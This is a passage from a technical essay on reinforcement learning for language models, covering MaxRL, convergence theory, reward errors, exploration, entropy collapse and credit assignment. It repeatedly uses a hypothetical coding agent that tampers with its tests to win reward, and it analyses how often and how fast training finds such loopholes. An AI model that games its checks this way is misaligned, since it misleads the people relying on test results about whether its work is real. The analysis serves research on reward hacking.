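Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. Since pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Dividing by k and summing over every k gives a geometric series:

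Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k = (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) ∇p = (1/p) ∇p

The gradient of expected reward contains only the first term of the sum, the gradient of pass@1. The other terms hardly matter when p is close to 1, but they make up nearly all of the sum when p is small.

Their method, MaxRL, recovers more of these terms by changing the divisor in the policy gradient. Suppose K of N rollouts succeed. The basic policy gradient adds up ∇ log π over the successful rollouts and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. A single success among 100 rollouts therefore produces an update 100 times as large. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average of this update equals the first N terms of the series, so extra rollouts bring the objective closer to likelihood. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they only reduce noise. With 16 terms, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets a weight of about 15, compared with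 1 for expected reward and about 10 for GRPO, which divides advantages by their standard deviation. Like the basic policy gradient, MaxRL makes no update if no rollout succeeds.

The most direct test in the MaxRL paper used image classification, where the supervised loss is available for comparison. The researchers trained a standard image network on ImageNet with cross-entropy, with MaxRL, and with a policy gradient whose reward was 1 for sampling the correct label and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy improved steadily. The policy gradient made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. MaxRL learned from the same kind of sparse successes and came close to cross-entropy once it had enough rollouts. All three objectives favour the same classifier, so the policy gradient failed because of how expected reward weights rare successes. That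 may also explain why Brantley and colleagues saw only a modest gain from giving reinforcement learning a loss with a known floor.

The other tests had no supervised loss to compare with. On a million generated mazes, a small transformer trained with MaxRL using four rollouts per maze did better than one trained with RLOO, a plain policy-gradient method, using 128. GRPO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving.

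The advantage was smaller for larger language models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, and MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four test sets. MaxRL most clearly improved the range of problems that the model could solve at all. Its pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons, and with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. These pretrained models already solve many of their training problems, so a weight that matters mostly at low pass rates has less effect.

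The likelihood weight isn't necessarily the best one. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of gradients, p^(−γ) ∇p, which corresponds to expected reward at γ = 0 and likelihood at γ = 1. A large γ makes the update noisy because it depends heavily on prompts where only one or two rollouts succeeded. If the goal is average accuracy after a limited number of steps, a large γ may also waste part of the update on prompts that will hardly improve. Zheng's analysis suggests choosing γ for each run, but it is theoretical and assumes that prompts don't interact.

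MaxRL's weight depends only on how often the checker accepts a response. If honest attempts at a prompt always fail and tampering passes once in a thousand attempts, p is 0.001, and the full likelihood weight would make the push towards tampering 1,000 times stronger. Tajwar and colleagues measured accuracy, and their mathematics tasks offered few obvious loopholes.

### Convergence in theory and in practice

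Despite the slow start in these examples, the policy gradient converges to the best policy in the idealised setting that Cen and Chi describe. The first proof, by Agarwal and colleagues, also requires small enough steps and some chance of starting from every state. The optimum lies at infinite logits, as it does for cross-entropy on clean labels. But the policy gradient is close to zero whenever the policy gives one action a probability close to one, even if that action is bad. By contrast, cross-entropy in this simple setting has a small gradient only near its minimum, because a confident wrong prediction produces a large one.

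Long tasks make the problem worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states in which the agent earns a reward only at the far end. If it picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient for long enough chains is smaller than (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, that is below 10⁻⁷¹, which a computer using 32-bit numbers would round to zero. The gradient is this small because the policy almost never reaches the end of the chain. The softmax isn't the cause, since the parameters here are the probabilities themselves.

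Agarwal and colleagues left the speed of convergence open but suspected that it could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirmed this with a problem that has at most three actions per state. Training starts from a uniform policy, visits all states equally often at the start and uses exact gradients. With |S| states, discount factor γ and step size η, it still takes at least

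(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to come within 0.07 of the best average value, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The states form a chain in which each one learns its best action only after earlier ones have, and its learning time is roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before. If one state needed 1,000 steps, the next in this sequence would need about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. Li and colleagues built the problem to be hard, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

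Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. The constant depends on the network and the response length. If nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, even if that reward is terrible. Designers can measure the standard deviation and treat a low value as a warning sign. For the coding agent, it is about 0.24 at the start and about 0.003 when tampering is rarest.

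Razin and colleagues also separated this effect from poor sampling. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient, and first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. For a simple linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time of order 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs only order log(1/s). If s = 0.01, these are 10,000 and about 5, ignoring constants.

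The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, but the remedy, running SFT before reinforcement learning, is still in use. On a question-answering dataset, the average training reward was 0.10 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when SFT came first. With SFT on only 1% of the prompts and for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. A few supervised examples make the desired behaviour common enough for the policy gradient to act on it. Raising the learning rate or making sampling more random didn't help.

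Even a response that the initial policy gives often can become hard to reach during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a one-prompt problem where the initial policy gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Sampling 20 responses and keeping the best would find it at least 97% of the time. But as exact policy-gradient training raises the average reward, it drives the probability of the best response down to an exponentially small value, and then needs exponentially many steps to bring it back. They call this *coverage collapse*. A KL penalty towards the initial policy doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy takes effect only after most of the drop in probability has happened.

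### Mediocre responses and errors in the reward

The honest solution in the coding example delays training because it is common and scores fairly well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analyse this kind of delay in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) and use it to classify reward errors by their effect on training.

Their policy is a linear softmax, in which every response y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training changes the weights, so a push on one response also moves others with similar features. The logit of y changes at the rate

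π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where A is the advantage and the sum runs over all other responses z. The product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive for similar responses, negative for opposed ones and zero for unrelated ones. If all responses are unrelated and their features have length 1, the formula reduces to the rule π_a(r_a − V).

Shang and colleagues consider a best response, a mediocre one, and a group of bad ones. They prove that if the best response is rare enough at the start, a policy trained on the true reward first concentrates even more on the mediocre response. The time it needs to approach the best reward is at least of order q^(−14/13), where q is the best response's initial probability. If the mediocre response got the lowest reward, training would need at most order 1/q. The mediocre response's higher reward can therefore delay training by an arbitrarily long time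 as q shrinks. In simulations with rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the policy stalled as predicted, but it moved directly to the best response when the mediocre one also got −1.

The proof assumes that the policy starts with at least 88% of its probability on the mediocre response, which is close to the trap. The coding agent starts with 10% on its mediocre response and falls into the same trap within 75 steps. Its delay also grows with the inverse square of tampering's initial probability, much faster than the proved minimum.

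A designer might expect every error in the proxy reward to do harm. Shang and colleagues show that the effect depends on the initial policy as well:

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets the top score | Harmful, since maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful, since training can stall there |
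| A response gets a wrong score below the initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
| An improbable response gets a wrong score | Benign over a limited training time |
| A mediocre response gets too low a score and is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial, since training is less likely to stall there |

The reward for tampering belongs in both the first and the fourth rows. Which of them describes the outcome depends on how long training lasts. For the fourth row, Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy up to time T (the number of steps times their size) if the wrongly scored responses have an initial probability of at most

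2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

Here ε is the permitted difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest feature list. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the wrongly scored responses must start with probability below about one in a million for T = 1, and below about one in 20 billion for T = 2. This condition is far too strict to be a useful guarantee for a real training run because it has to cover the worst case. The actual protection can last much longer. In the coding example, tampering starts at 0.1% and stays below 0.2% for more than 280,000 steps of size 1.

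Shang and colleagues state that the theory is simplified to a single prompt, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients. They therefore tested two of its implications on language models. In the first test, they trained four small models with 13 reward models each and compared how well different measures of a reward model's accuracy predicted the improvement. Ignoring errors below the policy's average reward usually made the predictions better, but the correlation stayed under 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve them, so this test offers little support for the claim about rare errors.

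The second test, on partial credit, fits the theory better. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also can't help if the model never follows both instructions at the start of training.

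*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its reward function gives full reward for success and partial reward for a fallback response. Once a policy has learned to always fall back, it has almost no gradient towards success. The results also depended so much on the size of the partial reward that this value needed tuning for every model and task.

### When a loophole stays out of reach

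The factor π_a that keeps training from reaching its optimum also keeps it from finding rare loopholes. For the coding agent, the optimum is itself a loophole, since tampering scores highest. This supports the hunch that a method that cannot reach its best-scoring policy will miss the loopholes that policy exploits. But the factor only slows training's progress towards them, and several ordinary choices can remove this protection.

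Shang and colleagues' results support all-or-nothing rewards when a full solution is rare but possible. The coding agent cannot produce a complete repair, so under an all-or-nothing reward only tampering would earn anything, and it would take over in about 580 steps instead of the 290,000 it needs with partial credit. Removing partial credit can therefore move a policy away from mediocre behaviour or towards a loophole, depending on which responses earn full marks.

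Similarity between responses is harder to control. In the rule with separate logits, tampering's logit initially rises at only 0.0009. If training on honest solutions carried over to tampering with a feature product of 0.013, tampering's logit would rise twice as fast, because the push on the honest solution's logit is 78 times larger. This is plausible because both responses involve running the tests, reading the failures and editing files. Wrong answers could push tampering's logit down if they also resemble tampering.

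A network also shares its weights across prompts, which the one-prompt theory leaves out. Li, Pandey and Chen show that training on a prompt whose checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every prompt, while training on a prompt whose checker rejects it makes it less likely. Each effect is proportional to how often the model gives the answer on the prompt being trained. A wrong answer accepted on only one prompt may therefore become rarer than the one-prompt theory predicts, while one accepted on most prompts can benefit from many small increases. Their experiment on a small network with exact gradients showed this pattern, though the step size determined whether the widely accepted answer ended up above its initial rate.

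The long delay is specific to the plain policy gradient. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, cancels the factor π_a in the simple softmax setting. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)² ε) steps, however many states and actions there are. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the success of PPO, which descends from natural policy gradient. This connection may matter little in language models. Tajwar and colleagues note that PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient when every update uses fresh samples, and Razin and colleagues prove that PPO's gradients vanish in the same way.

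Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only a familiar ingredient. They keep a strong KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current policy. If training solves each penalised problem exactly, then after t rounds the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) e^(ηt r(y))

where π₀ is the initial policy and 1/η is the strength of the penalty. A response's logit now rises with its reward, however rare the response is. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate versions, including simplified forms of PPO and GRPO, also reach near-optimal policies in a reasonable number of steps when the policy is a linear softmax and the reward is linear in the same features. For most prompts, the best-scoring response never falls below half its initial probability.

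If the best-scoring response is a loophole, that guarantee preserves the loophole. With η = 1, the coding agent would tamper more than half the time after 24 rounds. Each round takes many gradient steps, but the total number of steps no longer depends on a probability that shrinks as training goes on. Twenty-four rounds have the same effect as a single penalty of β = 1/24, or about 0.042, just below the value at which tampering overtakes honest work in the penalised optimum. A strong penalty in every round therefore doesn't keep the agent near its initial policy if the reference policy moves with the agent.

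## Exploration: learning only from behaviour the policy samples

The estimate that tampering would take over after 290,000 steps assumed exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients only from the rollouts the policy samples, so it does not directly reinforce a response that never appears among them, however high that response would have scored.

### The odds of sampling a rare behaviour

If a behaviour has probability p on each rollout, N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

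1 − (1 − p)^N

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any single response has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in the resulting 76,800 responses.

| Probability per rollout | Chance of appearing in 76,800 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance |
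|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7% | 3 million |

Here p is the probability of a whole kind of behaviour, such as tampering with the tests in any way. Any particular long response is far less probable, but training on one instance usually makes similar ones more likely too.

Sampling a rewarded behaviour once is seldom enough for the policy to learn it. In a control run by Lyu and colleagues, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems and often accepted empty ones, such as the bare words "Thought process:". The policy gave only five such answers in 76,800 rollouts, and training never made them common. To study exploitation of the judge, the researchers first had to add such answers to the fine-tuning data.

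Supervised training has this option for any behaviour, since the dataset can simply contain it, as often as the designers like.

Sampling does not bias the policy gradient. Averaged over many hypothetical runs, tampering gets the same push as under exact gradients, but within a single run the push comes in infrequent, large updates. With 256 rollouts per step, 77% of the first batches would contain no tampering, and a single tampered rollout would push the tampering logit about four times as hard as the average step does. Once training on honest work has cut the probability of tampering to 0.00002, tampering appears about once in 200 steps.

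Whole prompts can drop out of training in the same way, because a prompt contributes nothing when all its responses earn the same score. If the policy solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight responses will all earn the same score. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Falling entropy

Each update changes what the policy will sample next. A response that scores above average becomes more likely and fills more of the next batch, which leaves less room for alternatives. Researchers measure this narrowing by the policy's *entropy*,

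H = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and largest if all responses are equally likely. For language models, researchers usually compute it for each next token and average over the response.

The coding agent's entropy over its three responses starts at 0.33. It rises to about 0.7 as honest solutions become about as common as wrong answers, then falls to 0.06 by the time the agent works honestly 99% of the time. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that explains both phases. Each update changes the entropy by approximately minus the covariance between the log-probabilities of the actions and the changes in their logits, so entropy rises when a rare action is rewarded and falls when a common one is. Pretrained models tend to be confident where they are right,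 so their entropy usually falls from the start.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, with neither a KL penalty nor a bonus for entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. One curve fitted the relation between accuracy on held-out problems, R, and entropy:

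R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, but barely on which of three algorithms is used for training. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. Cutting the entropy from 1 to 0.5 then raises accuracy from 16% to 37%, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0 raises accuracy only to 50%. In general, accuracy is b − a when the entropy reaches zero. For one model family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

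It makes sense that improvement should end there, since a policy that gives only one response to each prompt gets no further updates.

Models do not always exchange entropy for accuracy, though. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have produced different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Entropy dipped early and then stayed near that level, yet accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of ordinary training. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to 0.63.

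Low entropy alone doesn't produce accuracy either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded models for confidence without checking their answers. Accuracy rose for about 20 steps, largely because the models followed instructions better. It then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, although one model already specialised in mathematics kept improving.

The limit that PPO and GRPO put on each policy change may be one cause of the collapse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Both methods commonly stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value. A token at 0.8 can then rise to 0.96, but one at 0.01 only to 0.012. Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by raising the limit to 1.28. However, Xu, Zhao and colleagues found almost the same collapse when they made only one update per batch, in which case the limit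 never applies (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, 2026). Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate how each token's update will change the entropy, and reweight the updates so that the increases and decreases cancel. If a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, they multiply the weight of the lowering updates by 0.5 and the weight of the raising updates by 1.5. This outperformed ordinary GRPO on mathematics. Cui and colleagues penalise changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their method in an open-source training library, it kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which GRPO's entropy plateaued. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 2.0 points higher than with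 GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model.

These gains are evidence that ordinary runs stop short of what the same model could reach. The remedies would probably also make the policy more likely to find loopholes in the reward, because sampling more unusual behaviour turns up exploits as well as real solutions.

### New abilities or reweighted ones

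A policy can lose variety and still improve on average. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its chance of solving each one at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the *base models* (before reinforcement learning) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems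 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one sound solution. The trained model's lower entropy does not fully explain the lead either. When they made its sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

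They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that even this improvement is incomplete. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on the same problems. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since no one has shown that a single network could pick the right solution to every new problem on the first try.

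Yue and colleagues found the opposite for supervised training. A model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The training examples contained solutions that the base model rarely or never produced, so it did not have to find them by sampling.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the reweighting view. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

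The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes largely from longer or more selective training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base model did not produce even under extensive sampling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes that run as about 2,000 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a KL penalty, policy resets and entropy controls, so the run changed more than the length of training.

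*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest prompts raised pass@256 above the base model's, but training on easier ones could lower it. This is consistent with overtraining, in which further updates on a problem the policy already solves reliably reduce variety and add little accuracy.

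Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so no solution is absent from the base model. Calling a problem "unsolvable" means only that the model failed a certain number of attempts, and a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average still has a 28% chance of failing 256 in a row. But for a training run with a limited number of rollouts, a solution with a probability of one in a billion is effectively absent.

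Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a model's solutions before and after RL training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, sampling 8,192 responses per step. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and drew 16 responses to each from the model before and after training. A language model described the strategy behind each response, and the researchers grouped the responses into *routes*. For example, exhaustive search and algebraic reduction would be different routes to the same answer.

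The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model's responses used three routes, and all 16 of the trained model's responses used the same one of those three. But across all questions, 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question used. For example, one question asked for occurrences of one pattern that lie close to occurrences of another. All 16 base responses compared the occurrences pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is faster.

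The 12.7% figure is weaker evidence of invention than it may seem. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so a second set of base responses would also contain some routes that the first set lacked. The binary search example is more convincing evidence of a large change in preference, since 11 of 16 responses used a method that had not appeared before.

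Results with many attempts improved in some cases and worsened in others. On mathematics, the most common pattern matched Yue's, with higher single-attempt accuracy and lower pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose for a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, although its single-attempt accuracy fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

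Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar new problems. If the KL penalty is very small but not zero, the policy ends up using only the strategies with the most support from training, in their original proportions. Without a penalty, the most common successful strategies displace the others, as happened with equally rewarded responses under exact gradients.

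If only one strategy solves a new problem, and the base model tries it once in 10,000 attempts, the model's pass@1024 on that problem is about 10%. Training can raise this to nearly 100% if the same strategy works well on the training problems, or lower it to zero if other strategies work better. Pass@N depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/N, which barely affect average accuracy.

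The model has a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot represent the invention of a new one. Its pass@1024 can still rise, so such a rise doesn't require invention. Success on other prompts can also make a rare behaviour common, as in Li, Pandey and Chen's analysis.

Supervised training can also narrow a policy. In the same model, SFT keeps only the strategies with the most support in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, SFT on mathematics made Gemma worse at every other kind of task tested. So a dataset can supply a behaviour that sampling would miss, but training on it may suppress valid alternatives it leaves out.

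### Plateaus in training curves

Khatri and colleagues studied how far additional computing power takes a run. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

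R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The run reaches half its total gain at C = C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run reaches 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

The curves predicted later results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and continued the run to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form for pretraining curves, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

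The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers, with nothing else changed, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The system used one set of processors to generate responses and another to update the weights, and their software gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so rounding errors distort it. The higher precision reduced the mismatch. Three repeated runs of the final recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, much smaller than the change.

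Precision doesn't always matter this much. In the final recipe, which also used a different loss, it made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one. Larger batches and some losses also raised the ceiling. Many other common adjustments, such as normalising advantages differently, mostly changed how quickly a run approached the ceiling.

The precision result shows that the lower plateau comes from the training procedure. The problems, the checker and the size of the network stayed the same, so the best achievable pass rate was essentially the same too. Since one procedure can approach 0.61, the plateau at 0.52 is not the optimum. The 0.61 plateau may not be the optimum either, and the curve doesn't show how much higher another procedure could get.

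These pass rates come from held-out problems, so some of the distance to 1 may be a failure to generalise rather than to optimise. Even so, the lower plateau is not an optimum for those problems. Accuracy on the training problems was also well below 1, reaching only 42.5% in the run where Yue and colleagues reported it.

In pretraining, researchers usually describe the loss as falling towards an *irreducible loss*:

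L(C) = L∞ + D/C^B

Ideally, L∞ is the entropy of the text, the same kind of floor as in the example with two answers to one prompt. In that case it depends on the data, and different training procedures should approach the same value if the models are large enough. In practice, fitted values of L∞ are extrapolations that can also include the limits of a particular network, and a bad optimiser can stall above the floor. But the dataset supplies the correct next token at every position, so pretraining doesn't have to discover it.

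Khatri and colleagues show that far beyond C_mid their sigmoid has nearly the same form as a power law, A − D/C^B, so the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised training. But the supervised limit, L∞, is meant to describe the data, while A describes what a particular reinforcement learning recipe achieves with a particular model and dataset.

Some researchers see no ceiling in their range. Cheng and colleagues cite three works from 2026, including Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, that use a *log-linear* law instead:

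R(C) = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. A pass rate cannot follow this law forever, because it would eventually exceed 1, but it may do so over the range that a developer can afford.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a log-linear law and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, but the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is therefore poor evidence that a run has no ceiling, because the middle of a sigmoid looks the same.

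Their theory gives a reason for both shapes. If u is the probability that the policy picks a strategy that works on the training problem, exact policy-gradient training with a very small KL penalty raises u at a rate proportional to

[u(1 − u)]²

Progress is about 640 times slower at u = 0.01 or u = 0.99 than at u = 0.5, so the curve rises slowly at first, steepens, and then flattens. But u still approaches 1 or a value close to it, so a ceiling near 0.6 must have another cause. Either the policy carries out some strategies badly on new problems, or the ceiling comes from something exact gradients don't account for, such as the policy never sampling some strategies that work.

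## Credit assignment: spreading one score over many decisions

Even when the policy samples a successful rollout, the score doesn't show which decisions led to the success. If a coding agent passes its tests after 40 commands, one command may be responsible for the result, and some of the others may have done harm. The plain policy gradient makes all 40 more likely. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed. Supervised training on a demonstration largely avoids this problem because every token of the demonstration is its own target.

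### How much information a score carries

A demonstration of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 targets. A pass/fail episode of the same length supplies one score, which carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. If the policy passes with probability p, the average information per episode is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail score carries 1 bit on average when the model's pass rate p is 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.1 and 0.08 bits at 0.01, where almost every episode ends in a predictable failure. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast compares this with a supervised label, which carries −log₂ p bits if the model gave the correct answer probability p. At p = 0.01 the label carries 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the score. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and above that the score carries more. But the essay argues that most of training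 happens at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement takes about the same computing power.

Longer episodes widen the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning in information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of pretraining text carries at most 16 bits, and perhaps 3 once training is well under way. An entire reinforcement learning episode carries at most one bit, whether it is a reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens or an agent's episode of a million. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and according to the essay, actual learning may follow them only loosely. Much of the information in internet text is also of little use, whereas information about success at a task nearly always matters.

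*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same count to predict that reinforcement learning needs very few trainable parameters. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze an eight-billion-parameter model and trained only an add-on with three million parameters, which worked as well as training the full model.

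In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%. In another of their evaluations, the untrained model already scored 88%, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. They argue that a demonstration mixes useful and incidental information, and SFT has to store both. In reinforcement learning, features that go with high reward add up over many samples, while the rest cancel out.

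A few bits can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly if the model can already produce the new behaviour. Singling out a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. By this count, a run that supplies 320,000 bits has ample information to find a rare solution or a rare loophole. This is an inference from the ceilings, and noise can make most of the bits useless.

### Noise in long episodes

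Write s_t for the gradient of log π for the token at step t. The plain estimate from one rollout of T tokens is then

R × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

Each s_t is zero on average, so the sum behaves like a random walk whose variance grows with the length of the episode. The final reward R multiplies every term, including those for tokens that didn't affect the reward. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sudden collapse of many long training runs to these two effects.

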